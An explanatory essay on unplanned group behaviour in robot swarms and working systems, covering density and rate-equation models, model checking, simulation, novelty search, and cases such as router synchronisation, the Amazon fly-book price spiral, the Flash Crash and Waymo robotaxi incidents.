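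If robots wander about a storeroom in random directions, a robot can cross a line on the floor from the left in the next second only if it is closer to the line than the distance it travels in a second. The number of robots within that distance is proportional to the density on the left multiplied by the speed there. The same holds on the right, and the same fraction of these robots are heading for the line on both sides, so more robots cross from the side where density times speed is higher.

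Robots accumulate where they move slowly, because traffic across the boundary between two areas balances when density times speed is equal on both sides. If a rough patch of floor halves the robots' speed, they end up twice as dense there as on the smooth floor around it, although none of them prefers it.

If crowding is what slows them, the effect can feed on itself. Suppose a robot alone moves at speed *v*₀, and its speed falls steadily with the density *ρ* (the number of robots per square metre) until, at four robots per square metre, nobody can move:

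*v* = *v*₀(1 − *ρ*/4)

Density times speed is then *v*₀(*ρ* − *ρ*²/4). It rises until *ρ* is 2 and falls after that, as these invented but convenient figures show:

| Robots per square metre | Speed, as a share of *v*₀ | Density × speed, in units of *v*₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.44 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.96 |
| 3.5 | 0.125 | 0.44 |

If 60 robots are spread evenly over a store of 50 square metres, the density is 1.2 robots per square metre. Suppose the density in one patch rises to 1.3 by chance. Density times speed is then 0.88 in the patch and 0.84 around it, so more robots leave the patch than enter it, and its density falls again. This negative feedback keeps the robots spread out.

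With 120 robots in the same store, the density is 2.4 robots per square metre. If the density of a patch rises to 2.5, its density times speed falls from 0.96 to 0.94. Fewer robots then leave the patch than arrive, so it becomes denser and its robots slow further. The feedback is now positive, and nothing in the formula stops the growth before the patch reaches four robots per square metre, when no robot in it can move. Doubling the number of robots, with the same program, has turned an even spread into a crowd.

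The 60 robots stay spread out only if they start that way. Suppose 35 of them start in a corner of 10 square metres, at a density of 3.5 per square metre, and the other 25 share the remaining 40 square metres, at a density of about 0.63. Density times speed is 0.44 in the corner and 0.53 outside it, so the crowd gains robots. For the same reason, removing half of a crowd of 120 robots might not break it up. An engineer would also have to spread out the robots that remain.

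Pausing at each meeting does not always slow robots sharply enough to start a crowd. Suppose a moving robot meets another once a second on average at a density of 1, twice a second at 2 and so on, and waits one second each time. It then spends half its time moving at a density of 1, a third at 2 and a fifth at 4. Density times average speed is therefore 0.5, 0.67 and 0.8 times *v*₀, and because it keeps rising, an even spread is stable. A crowd can start by itself only if pauses increase faster with density, as they would if robots were packed so tightly that each one bumped into a neighbour as soon as it set off again. BEECLUST avoids this difficulty because its robots wait longer in bright places, which slows them in one part of the room from the outset.

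The storeroom calculation treats 60 robots as a fluid, although a single robot entering a patch of two square metres raises the density there by half a robot per square metre. It assumes that the robots turn often and at random, that each one's speed adjusts at once to the density around it, and that walls have no effect, whereas real robots tend to get stuck along walls and in corners. It also ignores the edge of a crowd, where a robot facing outwards can leave even if those behind it are jammed. The threshold of 2 comes entirely from the invented formula for speed. To find out whether a real store has such a threshold, someone would have to switch the robots on, measure their speed at several densities, and check whether density times speed ever starts to fall as density rises. If the robots are switched off, as one might expect in storage, they cannot move and so will not gather.

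## Methods for predicting a robot swarm before it runs

The storeroom calculation was a small *macroscopic model*, a set of equations that describe group quantities such as density rather than individual robots. An engineer can solve such equations before building anything, but the storeroom's speed formula was invented, so nobody can tell whether the answer is right. In the stick-pulling experiment, researchers could compare their equations with real robots.

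### Waiting for a second robot

*Collaboration through the exploitation of local interactions in autonomous collective robotics* (Ijspeert, Martinoli and colleagues, 2001) describes a task that no robot could do alone. The researchers put two to six small Khepera robots in a round arena 80 centimetres across, with four sticks standing in holes. Each stick is too long for one robot to pull out, so the first robot to find it lifts it halfway and waits. If a second robot comes from roughly the opposite side, it grips the stick and pulls it all the way out. The first robot detects the pull and lets go, and an experimenter puts the stick back. The robots exchange no messages. A robot detects that another is holding the stick because its own arm rises more slowly than usual.

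The designers had to choose how long a robot should wait for help before giving up. Helpers rarely arrive in time if the wait is too short, but if it is too long, every robot may end up holding a different stick, with none left to help.

Lerman, Galstyan and colleagues, in *A Macroscopic Analytical Model of Collaboration in Distributed Robotic Systems*, turned the robots' program into *rate equations*, which state how fast robots pass from one activity to another. Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, in *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, give a simpler version in which a waiting robot gives up at random, at a constant rate, instead of after a fixed time. If *S* robots are searching, *H* are holding a stick and there are *M* sticks, then

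change in *S* per second = −*aS*(*M* − *H*) + 0.35*aSH* + *gH*

The first term counts searching robots that find a free stick and start to wait. The second counts waiting robots that a helper frees, and the third counts those that give up waiting, at rate *g*.

The other two numbers come from the robots and the arena. A Khepera drives at 8 centimetres a second and detects objects in a strip 14 centimetres wide, so it sweeps 112 square centimetres a second in an arena of about 5,027 square centimetres. It therefore finds any particular free stick at a rate *a* of about 0.022 per second, or once every 45 seconds on average. The factor 0.35 reflects that a robot recognises a held stick only if it approaches within an angle of about 125 degrees. From any other side, it also detects the robot holding the stick and mistakes the two for an obstacle.

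After a while the number of searching robots settles down. Successes then occur at the rate 0.35*aSH*. The total number of robots, *N*, is fixed, so the product *SH* is largest when half are searching and half are waiting: with six robots, 3 × 3 is 9, but 2 × 4 is only 8. Putting *S* = *H* = *N*/2 into the equation and setting the change to zero gives the best rate of giving up:

*g* = *a*(*M* − 0.675*N*)

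With four sticks and two robots, *g* is about 0.059 per second, which means an average wait of 17 seconds. The best wait rises to about 35 seconds with four robots and 72 with five. With six robots the formula gives a negative rate, which is impossible, so no best wait exists and a robot should never let go. This happens above *N* = *M*/0.675, or about 1.48 robots per stick. Helpers then arrive so often that more than half the robots are searching even if none ever gives up, and giving up would make the imbalance worse.

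The same equation shows how much a bad choice costs. Successes in this table are a share of the best rate that the group can reach:

| Average wait before giving up | Two robots: share searching | Two robots: successes | Six robots: share searching | Six robots: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 73% | 78% | 79% | 65% |
| 17 seconds | 50% | 100% | 67% | 89% |
| 60 seconds | 27% | 79% | 57% | 98% |
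| 300 seconds | 9% | 32% | 52% | over 99% |
| forever | 0% | 0% | 51% | 100% |

Ijspeert and colleagues found that when there were fewer robots than sticks, there was a best waiting time, and the success rate fell towards zero as the wait grew. When robots outnumbered sticks, the rate levelled off at long waits. Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg's curves for two, four and six robots have the same shapes as the measured ones, although the numbers do not match exactly. Martinoli and Easton's more detailed equations, with separate terms for activities such as avoiding obstacles, matched simulations quantitatively for groups as small as eight robots. In their review of probabilistic macroscopic models, Lerman, Martinoli and Galstyan (2005) concluded that such models can give quantitatively correct predictions, depending on their assumptions, their complexity and the quantity being predicted.

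### Where averages go wrong

Rate equations track average numbers of robots, which leads to a serious mistake with four robots and four sticks. If no robot ever gives up waiting, the equations predict that about three robots will be waiting and one searching, and that the work will continue indefinitely. But the searching robot is about as likely to find the last free stick as a held one. If it finds the free stick, all four robots are holding sticks and none is left to help, so the work stops permanently. A model that tracks individual robots, using the same rates, reaches this standstill after about 80 seconds on average.

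With 400 robots and 400 sticks, the equation predicts that about 100 robots will be searching at any time. A complete standstill is still possible, but all of those robots would have to find free sticks with hardly any successes in between, so in practice it never happens. The averages therefore predict the large group's behaviour well but the small group's poorly, even though the ratio of robots to sticks is the same.

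The method also requires that a robot's next action depend only on what it is doing now, or at most on how long it has been doing it. A robot that learns from its earlier failures needs extra equations to model. The equations also leave out any influence between robots that the modeller has not worked out. When Ijspeert and colleagues let their robots signal to one another, their probabilistic model no longer predicted the results, and they had to add two numbers fitted to the experiments and simulations.

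Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg's equations for robots that carry pucks to a home area reproduced how long groups of one to ten simulated robots took to collect twenty pucks, including the point beyond which extra robots slow the work down. This slowdown agrees with the puck-gathering experiment in which three robots beat four. But in the simulations, each encounter took longer in larger groups, because a robot dodging one neighbour often met another, and the modellers built that increase into the equations. So the equations fit well partly because they included a result from the simulations they were meant to predict.

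The equations take no longer to solve for 5,000 robots than for five, and an engineer can see from a formula such as *a*(*M* − 0.675*N*) which quantities matter. They also show, more directly than any number of simulation runs could, that the critical ratio depends only on how well a helper can recognise a held stick.

### Checking every possible run

When an engineer has to be sure that something never happens, an average isn't enough. She can use model checking, which searches every state that the robots can reach. She supplies a simplified version of the robots' program, with a finite number of states, and writes the property she wants to check in *temporal logic*, a formal language for describing what is always or eventually true. The checker either confirms the property or produces a *counterexample*, a step-by-step run in which the property fails.

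Alan Winfield and colleagues used temporal logic in 2005 to specify the behaviour of a swarm whose robots have short-range radios and are meant to stay in range of one another. In 2012, Clare Dixon and colleagues applied a model checker to a control rule for such a swarm. Under this rule, each robot counts the others within radio range. If the count falls below a threshold, the robot turns round and drives back. When the count recovers, it sets off in a random direction.

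One can find a weakness in this kind of rule by hand. Suppose the threshold is one, so a robot turns back only when it has no neighbour. Four robots, A, B, C and D, are in a line, each in range of the next. If B and C drift out of range of each other, the swarm splits into two pairs. Each robot still has one neighbour, so none turns back, and the pairs may drive off in opposite directions. A test with two or three robots would not reveal this problem.

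If the threshold is raised to five, a split can go unnoticed only when at least six robots stay together on each side, so the swarm must have at least twelve. A checker would struggle with that many robots. On an 8 by 8 grid, a robot with four headings and two modes, driving out and turning back, has 512 states. Three such robots have 134 million joint states, four have 69 billion, and twelve have about 3 × 10³², so Dixon's team worked with very small swarms on small grids.

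A *cutoff* avoids this problem. It is a group size at which the checker's result also holds for every larger group. In the radio example, the cutoff is 2(*k* + 1) robots, where *k* is the threshold. If a swarm below this size splits in two, the smaller part has at most *k* members, so each has at most *k* − 1 neighbours and turns back. A swarm of exactly 2(*k* + 1) robots can split into equal halves without any robot detecting it. A larger swarm can also split undetected, with the extra robots in either part.

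From 2013 on, Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio developed methods that, for certain classes of robot program, extend a check of a small system to systems of any size in this way. They tried the methods on the same kind of connected swarm. This restriction to certain classes is unavoidable because Apt and Kozen proved that no procedure works for every design.

A proof of this sort covers every run of the simplified program, which no simulation can do, but it applies only to that program. A robot on the grid moves exactly one square at a time and receives signals from every neighbour within a fixed distance, whereas a real robot's radio may lose contact behind a metal cabinet. An ordinary counterexample shows that a failure can happen, but not how often to expect it.

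### The reality gap

Most engineers would try simulation first. It requires the robots' actual program and a description of their bodies and surroundings, and it produces one possible run at a time. Ijspeert and colleagues used the simulator Webots, which calculated each Khepera robot's path and noisy sensor readings. With five robots, it ran about 15 times faster than real time, simulating an hour in about four minutes. Their probabilistic model, which replaced paths and sensor readings with random draws, was about 300 times faster than Webots and simulated an hour in less than a second.

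The programs moved from Webots to the real robots without changes, and the real robots behaved very similarly to the simulated ones. Programs do not always transfer this well. The *reality gap* is the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and in the physical world, and it has at least two sources.

Real parts differ slightly from simulated ones. Gauci's gathering robots reverse round a circle of radius 14.45 centimetres, with their wheels at 0.7 and 1 times full speed. The radius is proportional to the sum of the wheel speeds divided by their difference. If the faster wheel runs 5% slow, the sum falls from 1.7 to 1.65 and the difference from 0.3 to 0.25, so the radius grows by 16%, to 16.8 centimetres. The robots still gather, because after each lap they look for one another again and shift the circle accordingly. A program that drove a fixed route by counting wheel turns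 would not correct itself this way, so its errors would accumulate.

An engineer can allow for errors of this kind by measuring them on a few robots and repeating the simulation many times with random errors of the same size. She can't do that for the other source of the gap, an influence she has left out altogether. Examples are the plate that slid on top of the pucks and the lamp on Grey Walter's tortoises, which a simulation could easily have treated as only an indicator. An omission can also make a simulation predict a worse result than the real robots achieve. Daymude and colleagues' simulated robots jammed on a grid where nothing could slip, while real e-pucks slid past one another.

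*SyncSBC* (Raveendra, Mattson and Brown, 2026) reports results from both simulation and real robots. The robots had to agree, by passing messages to their neighbours, on when the whole swarm had settled into a behaviour. With the paper's new method, the first and last robots reached agreement less than 1 second apart on average in simulation and less than 3 seconds apart on eight real robots. With methods that seek agreement but don't synchronise it, the delays were over 10 seconds in simulation and over 15 seconds on the real robots. The simulation underestimated the delays but ranked the methods correctly, which may be enough for choosing between two designs.

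### Looking for behaviour that nobody specified

Model checking tests only properties that someone has specified, and a simulation shows only what happens under the program someone chose to run, so neither helps much with behaviour that nobody has thought of. In 2018, Daniel Brown and colleagues instead fixed the robot's body and asked what groups of such robots could do under any program.

Their robot had one sensor with two readings, like Gauci's, so its whole program was again a set of wheel speeds. The search selected programs for *novelty*, regardless of whether they were useful. The computer simulated a group running a program and summarized its motion in a few numbers, such as how fast the robots moved and how widely they were scattered. It kept programs whose numbers were unlike any found before, altered them slightly, and tried again. Finally, it sorted the collected motions into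 clusters, and a person looked at an example of each.

The search found gathering again, as well as *cyclic pursuit*, in which robots follow one another round a circle. It also found that robots can disperse, follow walls and mill round like ants or fish, which nobody had known to be possible with such a poor sensor. Changing the wheel speeds can therefore make the same robots spread out instead of gathering. Raveendra and colleagues ran gathering, cyclic pursuit and dispersal on real low-cost robots.

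For a robot this simple, a clever search is hardly necessary, because one can try every program, as Gauci's team did. But adding a second sensor with two possible readings gives four combined readings and eight wheel speeds to set. If each speed can again take 21 values, there are 21⁸, or about 38 billion, possible programs. Trying them all at one simulation a second would take about 1,200 years.

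The summary's weakness is that it treats two motions with the same average speed and scatter as the same, however different they look to a person. In 2023, Connor Mattson and Brown addressed this by showing people examples of motions and asking which were alike. The computer learned a measure of similarity from the answers and used it to guide the search. In simulations with two kinds of robot, this produced a richer collection of behaviours than the earlier method.

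This kind of catalogue is probably the most useful of the methods so far for predicting unplanned behaviour, because the designer can find surprises in it before the robots leave the laboratory. But the designer can't tell from it whether a behaviour is missing. The catalogue also covers only the group size and room that were simulated. A crowd that forms only above some density, as in the storeroom, would be absent from a catalogue made with ten robots.

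### Predicting from how much the robots jostle

In the storeroom, robots piled up where they moved slowly. Pavel Chvykov and colleagues proposed a much more general version of this idea in 2021, called *low rattling*. If something keeps pushing a group about in a complicated, nearly random way, the group will leave violently shaken arrangements quickly and linger in those where the shaking is weak. It should therefore spend most of its time in the latter. In their formula, the probability of finding the group in an arrangement *q* is

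*p*(*q*) ∝ exp(−*γR*(*q*)), with *R*(*q*) = ½ ln det *C*(*q*)

*C* is a table of how strongly the parts' movements fluctuate in that arrangement and how much they fluctuate together. Its determinant, det *C*, grows with the overall amount of random movement. The constant *γ* is about 1. If the fluctuations in one arrangement are half as large as in another, in each of two independent directions, its determinant is one-sixteenth as large and its *R* is lower by ln 4. With *γ* equal to 1, the arrangement with smaller fluctuations should be four times as common.

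The team tested this with robots that each have a body and two flapping arms and can hardly travel on their own. Three robots inside a ring pushed one another around. With some flapping patterns, they settled into an orderly, repeating dance, although no robot could sense the others. The dances were arrangements with low rattling, and changing the flapping pattern changed which ones appeared. When the flapping became more random, the order faded.

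An observer can estimate rattling from short recordings, without knowing why the robots push one another as they do. But she needs recordings of the arrangements she wants to compare, and a group of fifty robots has far too many arrangements to record. The formula also assumes that the robots move almost at random. Delivery robots steering to fixed addresses don't, so an engineer studying them at the doorway would do better to read the rule the robots follow.

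### Two learned models from 2026

Density equations and machine learning have recently come together. Jin and colleagues, whose robots move towards the emptier side, describe the whole swarm by the density *ρ* of the robots engaged in each activity, such as searching or carrying:

∂*ρ*/∂*t* = −∇·(*uρ*) + ∇·(*D*∇*ρ*) + *R*

The terms on the right describe robots moving with velocity *u*, robots spreading out from crowded places at strength *D*, and robots switching between activities (*R*, which does not mean rattling here). A neural network on each robot adjusts these strengths based on what the robot senses. Its training rewards success at the task and penalises motion that departs from the equation.

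Jin and colleagues tested whether the swarm stayed close to the equation by comparing the robots' actual density with the density calculated from the learned strengths. The gap stayed within bounds but widened temporarily when robots changed activity or rearranged themselves. This is limited evidence that the method can predict a swarm, because training had already pushed the robots towards the equation. The method makes a swarm more predictable, but nobody has shown that it forecasts a swarm built by somebody else. When some robots failed in the foraging task, the others carried on without retraining, though more slowly. The researchers warn that density estimates become less reliable for very small or sparse swarms, which fits the trouble with four robots and four sticks.

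Raveendra and colleagues identify a swarm's behaviour using measurements from the robots in it. Each robot measures the distance to whatever is straight ahead, and a neural network uses the recent readings to classify the swarm as gathering, dispersing or in cyclic pursuit. Trained on data from eight simulated robots, the network classified more than 95% of the test samples correctly, compared with about a third for guessing.

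The test was fairly easy because the researchers split the recording of each settled swarm into separate stretches for training and testing. The network was therefore tested on new parts of runs it had been trained on, not on new runs. Although the paper's title uses the term "behavior prediction", the network identifies the behaviour already under way and doesn't forecast the next one.

The system can still flag robots that behave differently from the rest. In one trial, the researchers stopped one of eight robots while the others dispersed, and the system's estimate that this robot was faulty rose. In another, it singled out two robots that were running a different program from the rest. Two trials are too few to give an error rate. The network also has labels for only three behaviours, so if the whole swarm slipped into an unplanned fourth, no robot could identify it. The system would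 not raise an alarm either, because all the robots would be behaving alike.

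## Unplanned group behaviour in working systems: routers, pricing and trading programs, robotaxis

Outsiders are often the first to notice unplanned behaviour in working systems. A biologist noticed one example while shopping for a textbook, and people trying to sleep above a car park noticed another. Outsiders see only the outcome, which can arise because the machines influence one another or because they all react separately to the same thing. *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) mentions a harmless case of the second kind. Internet traffic peaked every hour on the hour as several users fetched the latest weather map from Colorado. Their computers shared a clock, but each would still have fetched the map on the hour if it had been running alone.

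### Routers that fell into step

A router passes data between computer networks. In many networks in the late 1980s, each router also sent out a message at regular intervals to keep the other routers' routes up to date. In 1988, the routers on a local network at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California were all sending these messages at the same time within hours of a restart. Engineers had assumed that the messages would be spread evenly over time because the routers' timers started at different moments.

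The cause was the rule for setting the timer. A router sent its message, dealt with any that arrived in the meantime, and only then set its timer for the next one. In Floyd and Jacobson's model, a router takes 0.11 seconds to send a message or process an incoming one, and the timer runs for 121 seconds, plus or minus a random amount of up to 0.1 seconds.

Suppose router A's timer runs out, and router B's runs out 0.05 seconds later, while A is still busy. Each has two messages to handle, its own and the other's. Both finish 0.22 seconds after A started, so they reset their timers at the same moment. They stay synchronized until the random variation puts their timers more than 0.11 seconds apart.

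A group of routers in step then absorbs others. In a group of ten, each router handles ten messages before it sets its timer, so the group's cycle is about 0.9 seconds longer than a lone router's. The group slips later by that amount each round and absorbs any router whose timer it runs into. At that rate, it would pass through the whole two-minute cycle in about four and a half hours. A pair slips by only 0.08 seconds a round.

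Larger groups also break up less often. The first router escapes only if its timer runs out more than 0.11 seconds before the next one does. If *c* is the handling time, *r* the largest random variation and *i* the number of routers in the group, the probability of this in any round is

(1 − *c*/2*r*)ⁱ

With the figures above, the chance that a group of i members splits is 0.45ⁱ, which is 20% for a pair, 2% for a group of five and about 1 in 9 million for a group of twenty. This is positive feedback, because a larger group grows faster and is harder to split.

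Once a network passes a certain number of routers, the messages switch abruptly from being almost always spread out to being almost always in step. Floyd and Jacobson calculated that this threshold was 22 routers when the random variation was 0.3 seconds either way. Adding a single router can therefore synchronise a whole network, and tests on a smaller network would not reveal the risk. Floyd and Jacobson called their calculation explanatory rather than predictive. It shows why there is a threshold but may put it at the wrong number, and the times it gave for groups to form or dissolve were two or three times longer than in their simulations.

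Their main solution was more randomness. If the variation is 1.1 seconds either way, a group of twenty loses its first member in more than a third of all rounds. To be safe, they suggested drawing each interval at random between 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal period, much as the robots at the doorway can draw their waiting times. Another option was to set the timer at once, before handling any messages. That removes the influence between routers, but then nothing would separate routers that start together after a power cut.

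In 1992, Floyd and Jacobson sent test packets from Berkeley to Harvard and MIT. At least 3% were lost, and in the run they illustrate, the losses came every 90 seconds. Some routers on the way could not forward data while they processed large routing messages. New software let them do both at once, but it remained unclear whether synchronised routing messages had contributed to the losses, and Floyd and Jacobson had no direct evidence that such synchronisation had done any harm.

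### Two booksellers and a book about flies

In 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91, Eisen wrote in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. The more expensive new copy cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

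Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, used programs to set their prices. Profnath's price was 99.83% of bordeebook's, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), and bordeebook's was 1.270589 times profnath's, according to Eisen, quoted in Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon*. Sellers ordinarily undercut rivals slightly, as profnath did. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a higher price to make a profit.

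Each time both programs had acted, the price was 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268 times what it had been, an increase of almost 27%. Starting from the prices that Eisen's laboratory saw, the two rules give:

| Cycle | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.73 million | $2.20 million |
| 1 | $2.19 million | $2.79 million |
| 2 | $2.78 million | $3.54 million |
| 5 | $5.68 million | $7.22 million |
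| 10 | $18.65 million | $23.70 million |

The tenth cycle comes within about $40 of the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

The rise was emergent because it depended on both programs. If either seller had fixed its price, the other's program would have made one more change and then stopped. Reading one program would not have revealed the problem, because the price rises only if the product of the two multipliers is more than 1. If bordeebook had asked for 0.1% more than profnath instead of 27%, the product would have been 0.9993 and the price would have slowly fallen. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a Financial Times report that sellers can also set software to stay $1 below their rivals. Two sellers who both did that would drive the price down until one of the programs reached its minimum price.

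Somebody at profnath eventually noticed and cut the price to $106.23. Bordeebook's program followed with $134.97, again 1.27 times as much. The loop was still in place, so if neither seller changed its rule or set a maximum, the book would pass $23 million again after 51 more cycles.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. About 8,000 shares and funds lost as much as 15%, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. Staff of the two market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published their findings on 30 September.

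In the official account, the trouble started with a program selling futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the main passages and identifies the seller as Waddell & Reed, an investment firm in Kansas. The program had 75,000 contracts to sell and aimed to sell 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly that used up the order. Selling them all at that rate required the market to trade about 833,000 contracts. The program finished within 20 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, so the market must have traded more than 40,000 contracts a minute on average.

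Much of that trading involved no lasting buyer. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts. When too few other investors wanted them, the programs began selling them to one another, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. The regulators found that in one 14-second period, these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but together ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

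The selling program's rule ignored whether buyers were keeping contracts or reselling them. Suppose, using invented figures, that trading among the fast programs doubled the market's volume from 40,000 contracts a minute to 80,000. The selling program would double its own sales, from 3,600 a minute to 7,200, just as buyers were running out. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report's warning that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity, meaning how easily people can trade without moving the price.

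The futures fell about 3% between 2.41 and 2.44 p.m., then fell faster after 2.45. Traders who profit from price differences between markets bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in them for five seconds, and their price then began to recover. The regulators later introduced a similar safeguard for individual shares. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), exchanges had to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. Such a halt interrupts the loop long enough for people to step in, without changing any trading program's rule.

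Not everyone in the industry accepted the official account, and Euromoney suggested that the "hot potato" trading might be a distraction from the real cause. In 2015, the American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with pushing prices down that day by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. Trading records show that the fast programs passed contracts back and forth, but not what would have happened without the big sale or without Sarao's orders. Unlike the two booksellers' rules, the many trading programs' rules are mostly secret, so nobody can rerun the day with one program removed.

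### Honking in a San Francisco car park

Robotaxis are the nearest real counterpart to the stored robots in Lanning's speech. They gather in car parks when they have no passengers, but only because their operator sends them there. In late July 2024, driverless cars run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began honking at one another in a rented lot in San Francisco, often around four or five in the morning.

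Earlier that year, Waymo had given its cars a feature to prevent low-speed collisions by honking when another car reversed too close to them. The company told CBS News that the feature had worked well in the city, but that it hadn't expected so much honking in its own car parks (*Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors*). A Waymo director, Vishay Nihalani, later explained that the cars didn't recognise each other as Waymos and honked as they would at human drivers, NBC Bay Area reported.

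Waymo needed several attempts to stop the noise. Newser's *Waymo Says It's Stopped the Overnight Honking* (2024) reports that the company announced a software update on 13 August, but neighbours heard honking again that night. Waymo then said the update had stopped the honking in the lot but had led to a jam on the adjoining street, and it changed the feature again on 14 August. The honking returned at the weekend, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. By 19 August, Nihalani said the updates prevented the cars from honking at each other in and around this lot, which suggests a local exception rather than a general solution. Pena's *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess* (2024) adds that Waymo would love a feature that identifies its other cars.

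The honking came from interaction between the cars, because a single Waymo in an empty lot would not have honked. Nothing in Waymo's explanation suggests that one car's horn set off another's, although heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes chain reactions. Crowding is enough to explain the noise. If ten cars reverse one after another, and each passes close to three others, there are thirty honks without any chain reaction. Sophia Tung, a neighbour who streamed the lot live on YouTube, observed that the honking got worse when cars bunched up or queued into the street, which also fits this explanation.

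Waymo cars have also blocked one another. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* reports that some of them touched at low speed and stayed put until staff drove them back to the depot. This resembles the standstill at the doorway, but the video shows only the aftermath, so it's unclear whether each car was waiting for another.

### A power cut and a cul-de-sac

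On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at its height, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo gave its own account in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks for confirmation before it goes. Waymo introduced these checks when it had few cars, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. In this larger one, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in a day, and Waymo received requests faster than it could answer them. Some cars had to wait for a reply, which added to the congestion.

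The long waits were group behaviour, because each car's request held up those behind it. The requests themselves were not, since every car followed the same rule. A single Waymo in the same power cut would have sent the same request, but it would have had an answer quickly. Suppose the company can answer 20 requests a minute (Waymo hasn't published the real number). If the fleet sends 30 a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute, and after half an hour a new request has 300 ahead of it and waits 15 minutes. A fleet half the size, sending 15 a minute, would have hardly any queue.

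Waymo temporarily paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce the number of requests, but a different emergency could cause another surge just as fast. Two engineering professors, Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, want to require additional permits for fleets above a certain size, according to a Reuters report, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). Their proposal makes sense because a larger fleet can send more requests at once, although the critical size depends on how many requests the company can handle.

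In Atlanta in May 2026, residents of a dead-end street complained that empty Waymos kept driving in, circling and leaving. One resident counted 50 cars between six and seven in the morning, WSB-TV reported. When somebody put a child-safety sign in the road, it blocked the cars, and at one point eight were stuck trying to turn round. Waymo told ABC News that it had worked with its fleet partner to address "this routing behavior" (Bernabe, 2026, *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac*). Waymo did not explain why the cars had gone there.

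The cars could have appeared to gather even if none of them affected the others. Fifty cars an hour is one every 72 seconds. If each takes three minutes to drive in and out, two or three will be in the street at any time. If a sign blocks the way and each car needs ten minutes to turn round, there will be about eight, the number that the resident saw. The cars may well have got in one another's way while turning, but the most likely reason for the traffic is that the same routing software or dispatcher sent one car after another to the same place. A resident could have gathered some evidence on this by noting whether cars still came when no other Waymo was nearby.

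### Mogul's classification

In his 2006 paper, Mogul sorted emergent misbehaviour in computer systems in two ways, by what goes wrong and by what causes it. His kinds of misbehaviour are:

- thrashing, in which a system spends most of its effort on overheads and gets little useful work done
- unwanted synchronisation
- unwanted oscillation
- deadlock
- livelock, in which the parts keep acting but make no progress
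- phase change, an abrupt shift in behaviour after a small change in conditions
- chaotic behaviour

The causes on his other list are unexpected sharing of a resource, massive scale, decentralised control, parts that work alone but not in combination, misconfiguration, unexpected inputs or loads, and delays in sharing information. His scheme fits some of the cases above much better than others:

| Case | Kind of misbehaviour | Likely causes |
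|---|---|---|
| Routers | synchronisation, phase change | decentralised control |
| Book prices | none fits | parts that work alone but not in combination |
| Flash Crash | thrashing, in the passing of contracts | unexpected load, decentralised control |
| Honking | none fits | unexpected inputs |
| Power cut | phase change, if the queue grew suddenly | unexpected load, massive scale, shared staff |
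| Cul-de-sac | unknown | perhaps misconfiguration |

The first list has no category for a price that grows without limit or a car park full of honking cars. Mogul was writing about computing, and Rushby notes in his slides that most of the examples come from operating systems and networks and involve slow or unfair service. The causes apply better to cars and shops.

However, the scheme doesn't separate interaction from shared error. "Unexpected inputs or loads" covers both the crowded car park and the dark traffic lights, but an engineer would have to test the repairs differently. She can check on one car whether new information about power cuts stops it from asking for help, then copy the update to the whole fleet. But she could not have learned from testing one car that Waymo's first fix for the honking would be followed by a jam in the next street.

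## Agents that learn: when the rules are not written by anyone

The booksellers' prices rose because of two multipliers, and anyone who had seen both could have predicted the rise. A program that learns has no comparable written rule from which to predict its behaviour. In *reinforcement learning*, the designer writes a *reward*, a number that scores each outcome, and a method that makes actions more likely after they have led to high rewards. The program tries out actions, usually in a simulation, and the method adjusts a set of stored numbers that determine what the program does next. After training, the agent's local rule consists of these numbers, which nobody wrote and which may number in the millions.

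### A moving target

When several agents learn at once, each one's learning changes the conditions for the others. Suppose two delivery robots meet at a doorway once a day and adjust overnight. Each chooses the action that would have worked best the day before, so it goes first if the other waited and waits if the other went. If both wait on Monday, both go on Tuesday and block each other, both wait on Wednesday, and so on. Each robot adapts to what the other did the day before, but the other has also changed overnight. An engineer who recorded one robot on Monday and expected it to do the same on Tuesday would be wrong, even if the recording was accurate.

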